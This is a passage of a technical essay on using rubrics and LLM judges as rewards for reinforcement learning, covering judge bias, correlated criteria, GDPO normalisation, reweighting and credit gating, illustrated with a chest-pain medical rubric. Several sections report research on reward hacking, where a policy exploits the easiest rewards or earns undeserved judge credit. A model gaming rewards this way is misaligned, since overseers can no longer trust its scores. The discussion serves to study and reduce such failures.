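Averaging over random orders is usually enough to find the best proposal, but Li and Ding show that it can mislead when comparing groups. They simulated two groups with the same average quality but much more variation in one. With 150 batches, a test on average acceptance rates wrongly found a difference 55% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. The chance of acceptance doesn't rise in a straight line with quality, so groups with equal average quality can have different acceptance rates. This matters less for rubric scores if the team wants to know the share of criteria met itself.

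The contrast effect may not apply to rubrics. Proposals in the same call compete with each other, so accepting one may raise the standard for the next, but the criteria for a single answer don't compete. Zhang and colleagues' small judge became more generous when it judged criteria together. Fitting Li and Ding's model to rubric verdicts would help settle this, since a positive β would suggest a halo effect and a negative β a contrast effect.

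The last term in the model, the leniency of each call, may matter more for training because it varied considerably. In a call one standard deviation more lenient than average, a proposal with an even chance of acceptance would have a 66% chance with Gemini and a 75% chance with GPT-5.4-mini. In batched training, each rollout gets its own call. If leniency varies as much with rubrics, a rollout could score higher than an equally good one just because its call was more lenient. Adding criteria to the rubric wouldn't average this out, because the same call would judge them all.

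## Does a longer rubric give a more reliable score?

Errors on a single criterion should partly cancel out in a longer rubric, but leniency that affects a whole call to the judge should not. How much a longer rubric helps therefore depends on which errors the judge makes.

### Errors in one direction

Errors can only cancel if they go both ways. Mahmoud and colleagues had seven candidate training judges grade answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. They report false positives and false negatives as shares of all verdicts, so these two shares and the rate of agreement with the reference panel add up to 100%. Subtraction then gives the bias:

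judge's pass rate = panel's pass rate + false positives − false negatives

In science, GPT-4o-mini has 19.8% false positives and 4.4% false negatives, so it marks 15.4 percentage points more criteria as met than the panel does.

| Judge | Medicine: agreement | Medicine: inflation | Science: agreement | Science: inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 1.4 | 93.0% | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 1.6 | 92.1% | 3.1 |
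| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 6.3 | 90.4% | 7.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.4% | 0.5 | 90.8% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 4.8 | 84.8% | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 3.5 | 75.8% | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 36.1 | 67.5% | 29.5 |

A longer rubric makes an inflated score look more precise, but the score is inflated by the same proportion. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a science answer gains about 1.5 criteria on a 10-criterion rubric and about 15 on a 100-criterion rubric.

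How often a judge agrees with the panel is a poor guide to how much it inflates scores. In medicine, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-20b agree with the panel about equally often, but GPT-5-mini inflates scores by 6.3 points and gpt-oss-20b by 0.5. Differences of one or two points in the table mean little, though, because the panel's members also differ. In medicine, GPT-5.4 is 2.5 points harsher than the majority of the other two, and Gemini 3 Pro is 2.9 points more lenient.

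Inflation also raises the scores of weaker answers more, because a judge can only give a false positive on a criterion that the answer fails. In Zhu's test on short science answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. At these rates, an answer with two of ten required points gains 0.8 points on average, while one with nine gains 0.1. The gap between them shrinks from 7 points to about 6.3, so their order stays the same, but a comparison of two models with these scores would understate the difference by about a tenth.

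### How many independent criteria a rubric is worth

Now suppose that the judge's errors are balanced, so there is no bias on average. Errors on the criteria for one answer may still be correlated, for example because the judge likes the answer's style. Call the correlation between the errors on two criteria ρ (rho), and the variance of a single error σ². Averaging K independent errors gives a variance of σ²/K. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is larger:

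variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

K correlated criteria therefore reduce noise only as much as this number of independent ones:

effective number = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

| Criteria (K) | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 14.5 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 25.3 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| No limit | 50 | 10 | 3.3 |

With ρ = 0.1, fifty criteria are worth 8.5 independent ones, and no rubric, however long, is worth more than ten. The value 0.1 is only an illustration. A team could measure ρ for its own judge by comparing the judge's verdicts with experts' on the same answers.

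Suppose a judge gets 10% of verdicts wrong, half in each direction. If its errors are independent, going from 10 to 50 criteria lowers the standard error of one answer's score from 10 points out of 100 to 4.5. If the errors are correlated at ρ = 0.1, the standard error falls only from 13.8 to 10.9, and it cannot go below 10 however many criteria are added. This matters for GRPO, which ranks a few answers to the same question.

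The formula also applies to adding judges instead of criteria. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would have all been wrong on fewer than one item on average.

### Error bars and comparisons between models

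If judging errors on different questions are independent, adding questions to a test keeps reducing the noise in its overall score even after adding criteria has stopped helping. Suppose a team can pay for 10,000 verdicts from the judge above, with ρ = 0.1. The standard error from judging is 0.44 points with 1,000 questions of 10 criteria each, compared with 0.77 points with 200 questions of 50 criteria each. Using more questions also makes the result depend less on which ones the team chose.

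An error bar calculated as if every verdict were independent will be too narrow. HealthBench has about 9.7 criteria per conversation, so with ρ = 0.1 the part of the error bar that comes from judging should be 37% wider. The usual solution is to calculate one score per question and measure how much those scores vary, which doesn't require an estimate of ρ.

Zhu's data show that the correction can be much larger. Five of the 130 checklist lines account for 25 of the judge's 85 errors. The judge's error rate is 4.7%, and treating its 1,800 verdicts as independent would give a margin of plus or minus 1 point. Zhu instead resampled whole questions, which gives a range of 2.6% to 6.9%, about as wide as 370 independent verdicts would give. That range is rough because there are only 13 questions.

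When two models answer the same questions, some judging errors cancel when their scores are compared. For example, if the judge misreads a badly worded criterion for both models' answers, the difference between their scores changes little. But if the judge favors one model's style, adding criteria or questions won't remove that error.

### Redundant criteria

Criteria can also overlap in content, so that a longer rubric tests the same thing several times. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, derive an upper limit on how often a rubric picks the worse of two answers. Each criterion casts a vote of +1 or −1, and they assume that its average vote, μ, favors the better answer. If all criteria have the same weight, average, variance and correlation, their result simplifies to:

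chance of picking the worse answer ≤ exp(−½ × effective number × μ²/σ²)

If each vote is right 65% of the time, μ is 0.3 and σ² is 0.91. The upper limit on the error rate is then 8% for fifty independent criteria. With a correlation of 0.1, it rises to 66%, which guarantees nothing because guessing would be wrong only half the time. The true error rate may be much lower than the limit, but the formula shows why fifty correlated criteria can be less reliable than ten independent ones.

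Some criteria also favor the worse answer, which violates the assumption behind the limit. On 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a test of judges on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, GPT-4o picked the better answer 55.6% of the time without a rubric. With criteria that a model wrote from the question alone, that fell to 42.9%. Ties may explain part of the drop, because two answers often meet the same number of criteria.

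Shen and colleagues therefore build rubrics by splitting and pruning. A model writes criteria after seeing eight sample answers. If more than two of the eight meet a criterion, the model splits it into more specific ones. The procedure then removes criteria that overlap with existing ones and any that score an answer from a small Llama model above one from GPT-4o. It stops after 15 rejected proposals. Even with pruning, the average rubric grows from 7.4 criteria to about 20, and GPT-4o's accuracy rises to 70.0% when the criteria are weighted equally.

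Giving less weight to criteria that tend to be met together raises accuracy further, to 73.3%. Suppose a rubric has three equally variable criteria, two of which ask for an ambulance and have a correlation of 0.9. Each of these two gets a weight of 0.73, while the third, unrelated criterion keeps a weight of 1. The two ambulance criteria then make up 59% of the total weight instead of 67%.

The gain of 3.3 points is small for 350 pairs, but the adjusted weights also beat equal weights by 2.5 points on about 10,200 pairs rated by people. They helped most when the rubric was allowed to grow longer. When the procedure continued until 20 rejections, accuracy with equal weights fell from 70.0% to 66.3%, while accuracy with adjusted weights hardly changed (73.3% to 73.1%). One would expect this if the extra criteria mostly repeated earlier ones.

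For medical rubrics, I would be wary of such weights, because two criteria can be correlated for a good reason. An answer that recognises a heart attack will usually also tell the man to call an ambulance. Both criteria matter, and neither should count for less just because good answers meet both.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, tested whether criteria were redundant by deleting some of them. They randomly removed a few criteria from each training example for a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people prefer, and then retrained the model. Most examples originally had at least seven criteria. The model's accuracy was 95.65% before the deletions and never changed by more than 0.42 points.

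This shows that the average criterion could be dropped if the others were kept, but some individual criteria may still have mattered. A criterion about driving to hospital might decide one comparison in five hundred, so removing it would barely change average accuracy. Accuracy was also so high to begin with that many of the comparisons must have been easy.

Correlated criteria may still need separate scores when an answer has to pass all of them. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) scored 210 attempts on five criteria, and every pair had a correlation of at least 0.45. The paper concludes that the five probably measure two or three underlying qualities, but also found that each criterion added distinct information to the decision to accept or reject a report.

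*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) seems to show the opposite of redundancy. A model judged which of two images people preferred, and its accuracy rose with the number of rubrics that the system had generated for each training example:

| Rubrics generated per example | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69.8% |
| 5 | 70.2% |
| 10 | 72.1% |
| 20 | 74.4% |

But these are candidate rubrics, which the system merges into one before the judge compares the two images once, using the whole rubric. The experiment therefore shows that generating more candidates can produce a better rubric. It does not show that averaging 20 verdicts is more reliable than averaging five. With five candidates per example, adding examples of human preferences raised accuracy from 70.2% to 85.0%, a far larger gain than came from adding candidates.

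### Rubric Response Theory

Adding up points ignores which criteria an answer met. Rubric Response Theory, which Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, uses the whole pattern of verdicts instead. It borrows a model from exam design, where a question can be easy or hard and can separate strong students from weak ones well or badly:

chance that an answer meets a criterion = Φ(a × (z − b))

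Here z is the answer's quality and b is the criterion's difficulty. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Because Φ(0) = 0.5, an answer whose quality equals the criterion's difficulty has an even chance of meeting it. The discrimination, a, determines how sharply that chance rises with quality.

A small network predicts a and b from the text of the question and the criterion, and training keeps updating the network as the policy improves. The method then finds the value of z that best explains an answer's verdicts, given a normal prior on z centered at 0. It uses this value as the reward and ignores the rubric's points.

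Take just two criteria for the man with chest pain: calling an ambulance (10 points) and having a list of medicines ready (4 points). One answer meets only the first and another only the second. With a = 1 for both criteria, the inferred quality is:

| How often average answers meet the criteria | Ambulance only | Medicines only |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance 50%, medicines 2% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Ambulance 98%, medicines 50% | −0.4 | −0.6 |

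The answer about medicines wins in the first row because it met a criterion that almost no answer meets, and loses in the second because it failed one that almost every answer meets. The order depends on how often the policy's current answers meet each criterion, not on what would save the patient. A higher discrimination for the ambulance criterion could correct the first row, but this isn't guaranteed.

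### What the method gained

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B separately on four datasets, including medical and science questions from RubricHub. GPT-5.5 judged each criterion in a separate call. Averaged over the four datasets, the trained models met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria with the new reward than with GRPO on the usual points. The comparison is fair because the usual reward is close to the score that the test reports. On medical and science questions, the gains were 2.8 to 5.6 points in seven of eight groups of criteria sorted by difficulty. The answers were also shorter.

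The result didn't hold for the other two policies, where the difference was −0.2 points for Qwen3.5-2B and +0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. Each figure comes from one training run, and scores in Zhang and colleagues' experiments could vary by that much between runs, so the 1.7-point gain could be partly luck.

The model can also be used to choose which criteria to judge. A verdict is most informative when the answer is about equally likely to pass or fail. In the model, a criterion whose difficulty matches the answer's quality carries about five times as much information as one that is two units away, if both have a discrimination of 1. The method judges the criterion that is most informative for the group of rollouts, updates its estimates of their quality, and picks the next criterion.

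These are the average scores, as a share of the available points, with a network that stays fixed during training:

| Reward | Criteria judged | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Usual points | All | 73.8 |
| Usual points | Random half | 71.4 |
| Rubric Response Theory | All | 75.2 |
| Rubric Response Theory | Most informative 80% | 74.9 |
| Rubric Response Theory | Most informative half | 73.9 |
| Rubric Response Theory | Random half | 73.2 |

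The method matches ordinary GRPO while judging only half the criteria, and choosing those criteria carefully adds only 0.7 points over choosing them at random. Judging half the criteria cut the number of judge calls by 49% and the time per training step by 24–29% on medical and science questions. A team that already judges the whole rubric in one call would save less, because it would still need at least one call per rollout.

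Half a rubric can be enough, perhaps because many criteria don't distinguish between answers. In the same experiments, between 52% and 81% of criteria got the same verdict for all eight rollouts in a group. For Qwen3.5-4B on medical questions, the figure was 60.5%, so only about 12 of a typical 30 criteria could affect the ranking under the usual points.

The remaining criteria aren't all interchangeable, though. To keep a correlation of 0.95 with the advantages from the full rubric, the method could skip only 21% of criteria on average, and random selection could skip only 10%.

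### Do the criteria measure one quality?

The theory assumes that every criterion reflects the same underlying quality and that, once this quality is known, one verdict doesn't help predict another. Yazdani and colleagues tested the second assumption with 48 answers per question. They fitted the model to each rubric and looked for correlations between verdicts that it didn't explain.

The model accounted for 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of verdicts, and the remaining correlations were on average no larger than chance would produce. But among the most similarly worded pairs of criteria in medicine, 23.5% were more closely related than the model could account for, compared with 11.6% expected by chance. In science, the figures were 20.2% and 12.2%. The model's assumption of independence is therefore a reasonable approximation, except for near-duplicate criteria, which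 it treats as separate evidence.

The assumption of a single quality looks weaker. The average correlation between two verdicts was only 0.04 in medicine and 0.09 in science, so there was little dependence for a single quality to explain. An answer that meets one medical criterion is hardly more likely to meet another. When the team predicted each verdict from an answer's other verdicts, the predictions ranked an answer that met the criterion above one that didn't 65.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A plain average of the other verdicts did as well as the full model.

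The team randomly split each rubric in half and ranked the same rollouts with each half, using the usual points. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.27 in medicine and 0.22 in science. If the scores are roughly normal, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a consistency of about 0.58 for the full medical rubric of 30 criteria and 0.73 for 60 similar criteria. A longer rubric helps in this respect because the ranking depends less on which criteria the writer happened to include. The new reward raised tau only to 0.27 in medicine and 0.25 in science, so it can't make up for missing criteria.

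But two halves of a rubric can also agree because the judge makes the same mistake in both, so errors that cluster within answers can make the rubric look more consistent. In Zhu's test, the KR-20 was 0.52 with the judge's real errors and averaged 0.47 with errors scattered at random at the same rates.

Rubric Response Theory has the same weakness. Yazdani and colleagues deliberately flipped some verdicts and measured how closely the advantages still matched the original ones. When the flips affected only 30% of the criteria, a version of the method fitted to each rubric did better in all 19 settings than a plain count of criteria met, by 5.1 points on average. The verdicts on those criteria no longer varied with the rest, so the model could give them less influence. The method did worse than the plain count in all 19 settings, by 1.2 points, when the flips made the judge lenient towards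 longer answers. This leniency raises many verdicts on the same answer together, which the model treats as a sign of quality.

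## What changes when many criteria are optimised at once?

Judging errors distort a score whether or not a model is trained on it. Training adds another problem, because GRPO uses only the total score and pushes the policy towards whatever raises that total most easily. Even with a perfect judge, that may not be what the rubric's writer cared about most.

### What a single total hides

Very different answers can get the same total score. In the chest-pain rubric, an answer that only tells the man to call an ambulance gets 10 points. An answer that identifies a heart attack and tells him to rest, but never mentions an ambulance, also gets 10, so GRPO reinforces both equally. The rubric's five criteria allow 32 combinations of verdicts but only 17 different HealthBench scores. Twenty criteria of equal weight allow about a million combinations but only 21 scores.

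Criteria also stop providing a training signal once every rollout meets them, which researchers call saturation. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) updates the rubric during training for this reason. It measured how much scores varied in 32,653 groups of rollouts. When all the rollouts in a group had the same score, it was almost always because they all met every criterion, and rarely because they all failed.

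Among the criteria that still vary, the ones that vary most have the most influence on the ranking. If a share p of the rollouts meet a criterion worth w points, and the criteria are independent, it adds this much to the variance of the total:

w² × p × (1 − p)

Suppose 99% of rollouts mention the ambulance (10 points) and half mention the list of medicines (4 points). The ambulance criterion adds 0.99 to the variance of the scores, and the medicines criterion adds about four times as much (4), despite being worth fewer points. This is reasonable if the policy has already learned to mention the ambulance, but it wastes training if the verdicts on the list of medicines are mostly noise.

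Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, argue that combining rewards with fixed weights steers training towards whichever rewards are easiest to earn. According to *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), this kind of failure comes from the total rather than from any single reward. Even if each reward looks sensible, the policy with the highest total can be worse than one with a lower total.

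### Normalising each reward before adding

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a small change to GRPO in *GDPO*. GRPO adds the rewards and then normalises the total within the group, while GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding the results.

The simplest example has two rollouts and two rewards, each 0 or 1:

| Rewards of rollout A | Rewards of rollout B | Advantages, adding first | Advantages, normalising first |
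|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

In the second row, B is better in two ways, but GRPO gives it the same advantage as in the first row. GDPO doubles the advantage. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of rollouts, while the earlier examples divide by the full number, which would give ±1 and ±2 here.) GDPO then normalises the advantages across the whole training batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

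GDPO doesn't break every tie, as the third row shows. In that example, one reward is (1, 1, 0) across three rollouts and the other is (0, 0, 1). The second reward is always one minus the first, so the two have the same standard deviation and cancel out after normalisation. Every advantage is therefore still zero, although the paper says GDPO would give non-zero advantages here.

When GDPO breaks a tie between rollouts that meet equally many criteria, it gives a higher score to the rollout that meets the rarer criterion. Suppose the first of four rollouts meets only criterion A, the second and third meet only B, and the fourth meets neither. GRPO gives the first three the same score. Before the batch step, GDPO gives them 0.63, 0.37 and 0.37, because fewer rollouts met A. A rarer criterion isn't necessarily more important clinically, so a team still needs weights, which GDPO applies to the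 normalised rewards.

In training, GDPO did better than GRPO on most measures. On a test of calling software tools, average accuracy over five runs was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 40.9% and 39.2% for one with three billion. A common variant of GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, left the smaller model unable to produce the required format.

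Liu and colleagues also trained models to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.8% on AIME competition problems before this training, 29.4% after training with GDPO, and 23.1% after training with GRPO. GDPO made the answers much shorter with little loss of accuracy.

These experiments used only two or three rewards, computed by fixed rules or programs. They did not include GDPO with 20 criteria and a language model as judge, a setting where dividing by the standard deviation becomes riskier.

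### What one false fail costs

Suppose all 16 rollouts meet a criterion, but the judge wrongly fails one of them. The average is 15/16 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the unlucky rollout's normalised reward on this criterion is:

(0 − 0.9375) / 0.242 = −3.87

The other 15 get 0.26 each, so the false fail puts the rollout 4.13 below them. (With the sample standard deviation, the figures are −3.75 and 0.25.) On a criterion that half the rollouts meet, a pass gives 1 and a fail gives −1, so a real failure puts a rollout only 2 below those that pass. If the criteria have equal weight, one wrong verdict therefore outweighs two correct ones. When the rewards are added first, a wrong verdict cancels only one correct verdict. The batch step doesn't help, because it rescales all the advantages together.

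Longer rubrics give the judge more chances to make this mistake. If 18 criteria in a rubric of 30 are saturated and the judge wrongly fails 1% of the answers that meet them, a group of 16 rollouts will contain about three false fails. Setting a minimum for the standard deviation, or normalising groups of related criteria instead of single ones, would limit the effect of these errors.

Xie and colleagues calculate the usual advantage from a base reward alone, then add the rubric's verdicts as a separate adjustment. Each verdict affects only the words in the reasoning step it concerns, and a wrong one doesn't change the group average that the other rollouts are compared with. This suits mathematics, where an exact answer check can supply the base reward, but most clinical questions have no such check.

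### Equal weights, unequal influence

A judge can also return a score for each criterion instead of a yes or no. A common score is the judge's log-probability of answering "yes" minus its log-probability of answering "no". These scores vary in size across criteria because the judge's probabilities are much closer to 0 or 1 for some criteria than for others.

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's reward gain as its average score when answers meet it minus its average score when they don't. If the judge's score averages 12 when an answer mentions an ambulance and −8 when it doesn't, the gain is 20. A vaguer criterion might average 2 and −1, for a gain of 3. With equal weights, the first criterion has almost seven times the influence of the second.

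The difference between two answers' rewards splits exactly into three parts:

difference = base signal + gain imbalance + residual

The base signal is what the difference would be if every criterion had the average gain, so it depends only on how many more criteria one answer meets than the other. The gain imbalance is positive if the better answer meets the criteria with large gains, and negative if the worse answer does. The residual contains everything else, such as an unusually confident score for one answer.

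Suppose a rubric has one criterion with a gain of 20 and two with a gain of 3. One answer meets both vaguer criteria and another meets only the clear one. The average gain is 8.67, so the base signal favors the first answer by 8.67/3 = 2.89. The gain imbalance is −7.56, which makes the total −4.67 and puts the second answer ahead. (Fan and colleagues count all criteria equally, so they treat this as a wrong ranking. A doctor might disagree if the clear criterion were the ambulance.)

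The obvious remedy is to rescale the scores so that every criterion has the same gain. Fan and colleagues tried this with the true labels, which a team wouldn't have in practice, and the rankings got worse. The table shows how often a judge ranked a whole group of answers correctly, counting ties between unequal answers as errors:

| Judge and dataset | Raw scores | Equal gains | Yes-or-no verdicts | Clipped scores |
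|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.30% | 70.26% | 31.41% | 77.22% |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.87% | 12.39% | 2.30% | 16.11% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.89% | 79.14% | 62.83% | 85.37% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 36.99% | 21.95% | 17.17% | 42.12% |

Equalising the gains removes the imbalance but enlarges the residuals. Once scores are divided by the gain, a stray deviation of 2 points counts as a tenth of a pass on the criterion with a gain of 20, but two thirds of a pass on the one with a gain of 3. GDPO can have a similar problem, because it also divides by a number that may be very small. But the experiment doesn't test GDPO directly, because GDPO divides by the spread of the scores rather than the gain. Equalising the gains of yes-or-no verdicts also hardly changed the rankings in either direction.

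The column of yes-or-no verdicts shows how much harm ties can do. These verdicts come from cutting the same scores at zero, which discards all information about how sure the judge was.

The remedy that worked, Dual-Center Clipping, limits extreme scores instead of rescaling everything. It sorts all the scores in a group of answers, across all criteria, and splits them into a low and a high cluster so that scores lie as close as possible to their cluster's median. It then raises any score below the low median to that median and lowers any score above the high median to that one. As a result, no single criterion can change the difference between two answers' overall scores by more than the gap between the medians divided by the number of criteria. Most of the benefit comes from the upper limit. The method ranked 1,004 of 1,964 groups correctly with that limit alone and 1,007 with both.

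Clipping did better than raw scores in all four rows, but a better judge helped much more. On RubricHub-6, replacing Mistral-7B with Qwen3.6-27B raised the share of correct rankings by 22 points, while clipping raised it by 1 to 5 points.

The gain from clipping was larger in training. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks with 31 or 32 criteria each. On WritingBench, which has its own grading model, the policy scored 43.3 out of 100 before training. It scored 45.8 after training with raw scores, 48.5 with probabilities and 52.2 with clipped scores. The three repetitions of each run gave similar results. Nobody has repeated this in medicine or science, and the method needs a judge whose word probabilities are available.

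### Moving weight to unsolved criteria

Several methods change the criteria's weights as the policy improves. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates how saturated each criterion is and moves weight to the less saturated ones. Its judge compares rollouts in pairs and scores each rollout from 0 to 10 on every criterion.

The method first ranks the rollouts with the original weights. It then calculates each criterion's average score, counting the best rollouts most heavily, and divides by 10 to get the saturation P. The new weight is:

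new weight ∝ original weight × (1 − P)²

A final step restores the original sum of the weights. (The formula also adds a tiny constant to 1 − P, so that no weight reaches zero.)

For example, the ambulance criterion, with a weight of 10 and a saturation of 0.9, would get a new weight proportional to 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. The list of medicines, with a weight of 4 and a saturation of 0.4, would get one proportional to 4 × 0.36 = 1.44, so it would count about 14 times as much as the ambulance criterion. This shift makes sense for style criteria but is worrying for safety, where the last few failures matter most. A team could exempt safety criteria from the reweighting.

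In the experiments with science training data, the share of rollouts that passed the hardest criteria rose from 38–42% with fixed weights to 47–49%, depending on the policy. The pass rate on easy criteria also rose slightly, and the answers were 17–18% shorter. Updating the weights during training seems essential. On four general tests, the full method averaged 48.6, compared with 46.1 for ordinary equal weights and 46.0 for weights frozen at their first adjusted values.

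*Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces POW3R, which keeps the human weights for testing but changes them for training. It gives more weight to criteria on which the current policy's rollouts differ, since the policy can learn from those now. A criterion that no rollout meets therefore gets less weight under POW3R, whereas Focal Reward gives it the most weight even though it can't yet separate the rollouts.

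Contrast between rollouts can also come from a noisy judge, and one verdict per rollout isn't enough to distinguish that noise from a real difference between answers. Yuan and colleagues' method gives more weight to rewards that are lagging, unstable or no longer improving. If a reward is unstable because the judge is inconsistent, this amplifies the noise, whereas the gate in *RAR²* would probably drop such a criterion.

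### Credit that depends on another criterion

Weights alone may not stop a policy from favouring rewards that are easy to earn. In GDPO's mathematics experiments, the models learned to keep their answers short within about 100 steps, while their accuracy fell at first. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the length limit.

Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better, since this easy reward could then no longer make up for a wrong answer. With GDPO, a seven-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the length limit also rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

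Rubrics contain many such dependencies. Explaining why a heart attack needs urgent treatment is of little use in an answer that has blamed the pain on indigestion, but a weighted sum still gives credit for the explanation. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents GEAR, a method that reduces this credit. Before training, a language model reads each rubric and marks which criteria depend on which. Each link has a retention factor, the share of the second criterion's credit that remains if the first fails: 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the second criterion only applies when the first holds.

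The judge gives each criterion a score between 0 and 1, and GEAR adjusts the dependent ones:

adjusted score = own score × (parent's score + (1 − parent's score) × retention factor)

The parent is the criterion that another criterion depends on. If a criterion has several parents, the formula multiplies its score by one such bracket for each. Suppose the explanation of urgency scores 0.9 and depends strongly on naming a heart attack. If the parent scores 0.9, the explanation's score is adjusted to 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.83. If the parent scores only 0.2, the explanation's score falls to 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.32.

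Qwen2.5-7B scored 62.9 on 500 HealthBench conversations with GEAR, compared with 56.7 with a plain weighted sum. Hard gating, which removes all of a criterion's credit when its parent criterion fails, lowered the score to 54.6. Random links between criteria gave 55.8, so the gain depends on sensible links. The gain was about as large when GPT-4.1 graded the answers with HealthBench's official procedure, so it doesn't seem to be specific to one judge. People who compared 250 pairs of answers blind preferred GEAR's in 73% of the comparisons that weren't ties. However, they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, and no medical experts checked the facts.

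Hard gating probably fails because judges make mistakes. On 300 human-labelled cases, GEAR kept 65% of the credit answers deserved when the parent criterion held, while hard gating kept only 23%. GEAR still withholds a lot of deserved credit, but it gives far less undeserved credit than the plain sum does.

Rewriting the rubric achieves more than half of GEAR's benefit. Lv and colleagues added the condition to the text of each dependent criterion, with wording like "explains the urgency, having named a heart attack", and went back to a plain weighted sum. This raised the average score across medical, writing and legal tests and two policies from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. Rewriting the rubric is much simpler than using GEAR, and a team that writes its own rubrics could include the conditions from the start.

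*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups criteria into dimensions and awards a dimension's points only if every criterion in it is met. If a dimension has three independent criteria, the expected gain from meeting one is proportional to the chance that the other two are both met. If each of those has a 90% chance, the expected gain is 81% of the dimension's points. If one of them has only a 10% chance, the gain drops to 9%, so the policy gains little from meeting easy criteria when a hard one in the same dimension is unlikely to be met.

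Hard gates can work if the verdicts are accurate and the rubric is short. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues train a model to answer questions about images, with about three criteria per question. A judge extracts values such as numbers or dates from the answer, and ordinary software checks them wherever possible. A language model judges the answer on the remaining criteria. An answer gets no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.

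This raised the average over 15 visual tests by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with rewarding only the final answer. The comparison covers the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the gate contributed. Software checks also made the rewards harder to cheat. The judge gave undeserved credit on 21.2% of adversarial cases without them and 18.0% with them.

With long rubrics, these gates would wrongly reject many more good answers. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of met criteria and its errors are independent, a perfect answer passes three essential criteria 86% of the time but ten only 60% of the time. Huang and colleagues also tested a hard veto as a baseline, and it scored lower than ordinary fixed weights on HealthBench with all three of their policies.

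Yu and colleagues' other change to the reward could add to the problem. When the scores on a criterion are all high, the method rescales them so that the lowest in the group becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. This helps to separate similar answers, such as document transcriptions that score 0.91 and 0.99. But the gate treats 0.5 as only partly met, so an answer that scores 0.91 on two essential criteria can lose its entire reward because another answer scored 0.99 on both. This should be rare with three criteria per question, but with 20 graded criteria, most answers in a group could lose their reward.

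### One class of criteria at a time

Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, avoid the overall sum by training on one of HealthBench's five axes at a time, a method they call ARL. The reward in each stage is the weighted share of criteria met on the current axis, and criteria on the other four axes earn no reward.

Trained on 4,000 conversations and tested on the other 1,000, ARL beat the usual sum for all four sizes of Qwen3, averaged over five runs:

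| Policy | Usual sum | ARL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 |

Lan and colleagues attribute the gain to differences in reward variance. If the rewards for the axes aren't perfectly correlated, their average varies less than each one does. Within a group of 16 rollouts, they measured a variance of 0.10 for the overall reward and 0.16 to 0.20 for single axes. They argue that a smaller variance makes good and mediocre answers harder to tell apart.

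That can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any uniform shrinking. The size of the real differences matters only relative to the noise, and averaging several criteria reduces the noise too.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) offers a more plausible reason, which it calls criterion dilution. When a judge compares two rollouts on the whole rubric, every criterion affects the result, so the result is weak evidence of which rollout is better on any one of them. Comparing the rollouts on a single criterion removes this ambiguity, but the policy then learns nothing about the other criteria at the same time. The argument therefore doesn't settle which approach teaches the policy more overall.

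During an ARL stage on communication quality, a policy loses no reward if it stops telling patients to call an ambulance. Lan and colleagues found that the order of the axes affects the results, and they developed a search for a good order. The axes are also very unequal in size. Communication quality has 8% of the criteria, or less than one per conversation on average, so the policy can't learn anything from many conversations in that stage.

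### A reward for heart questions

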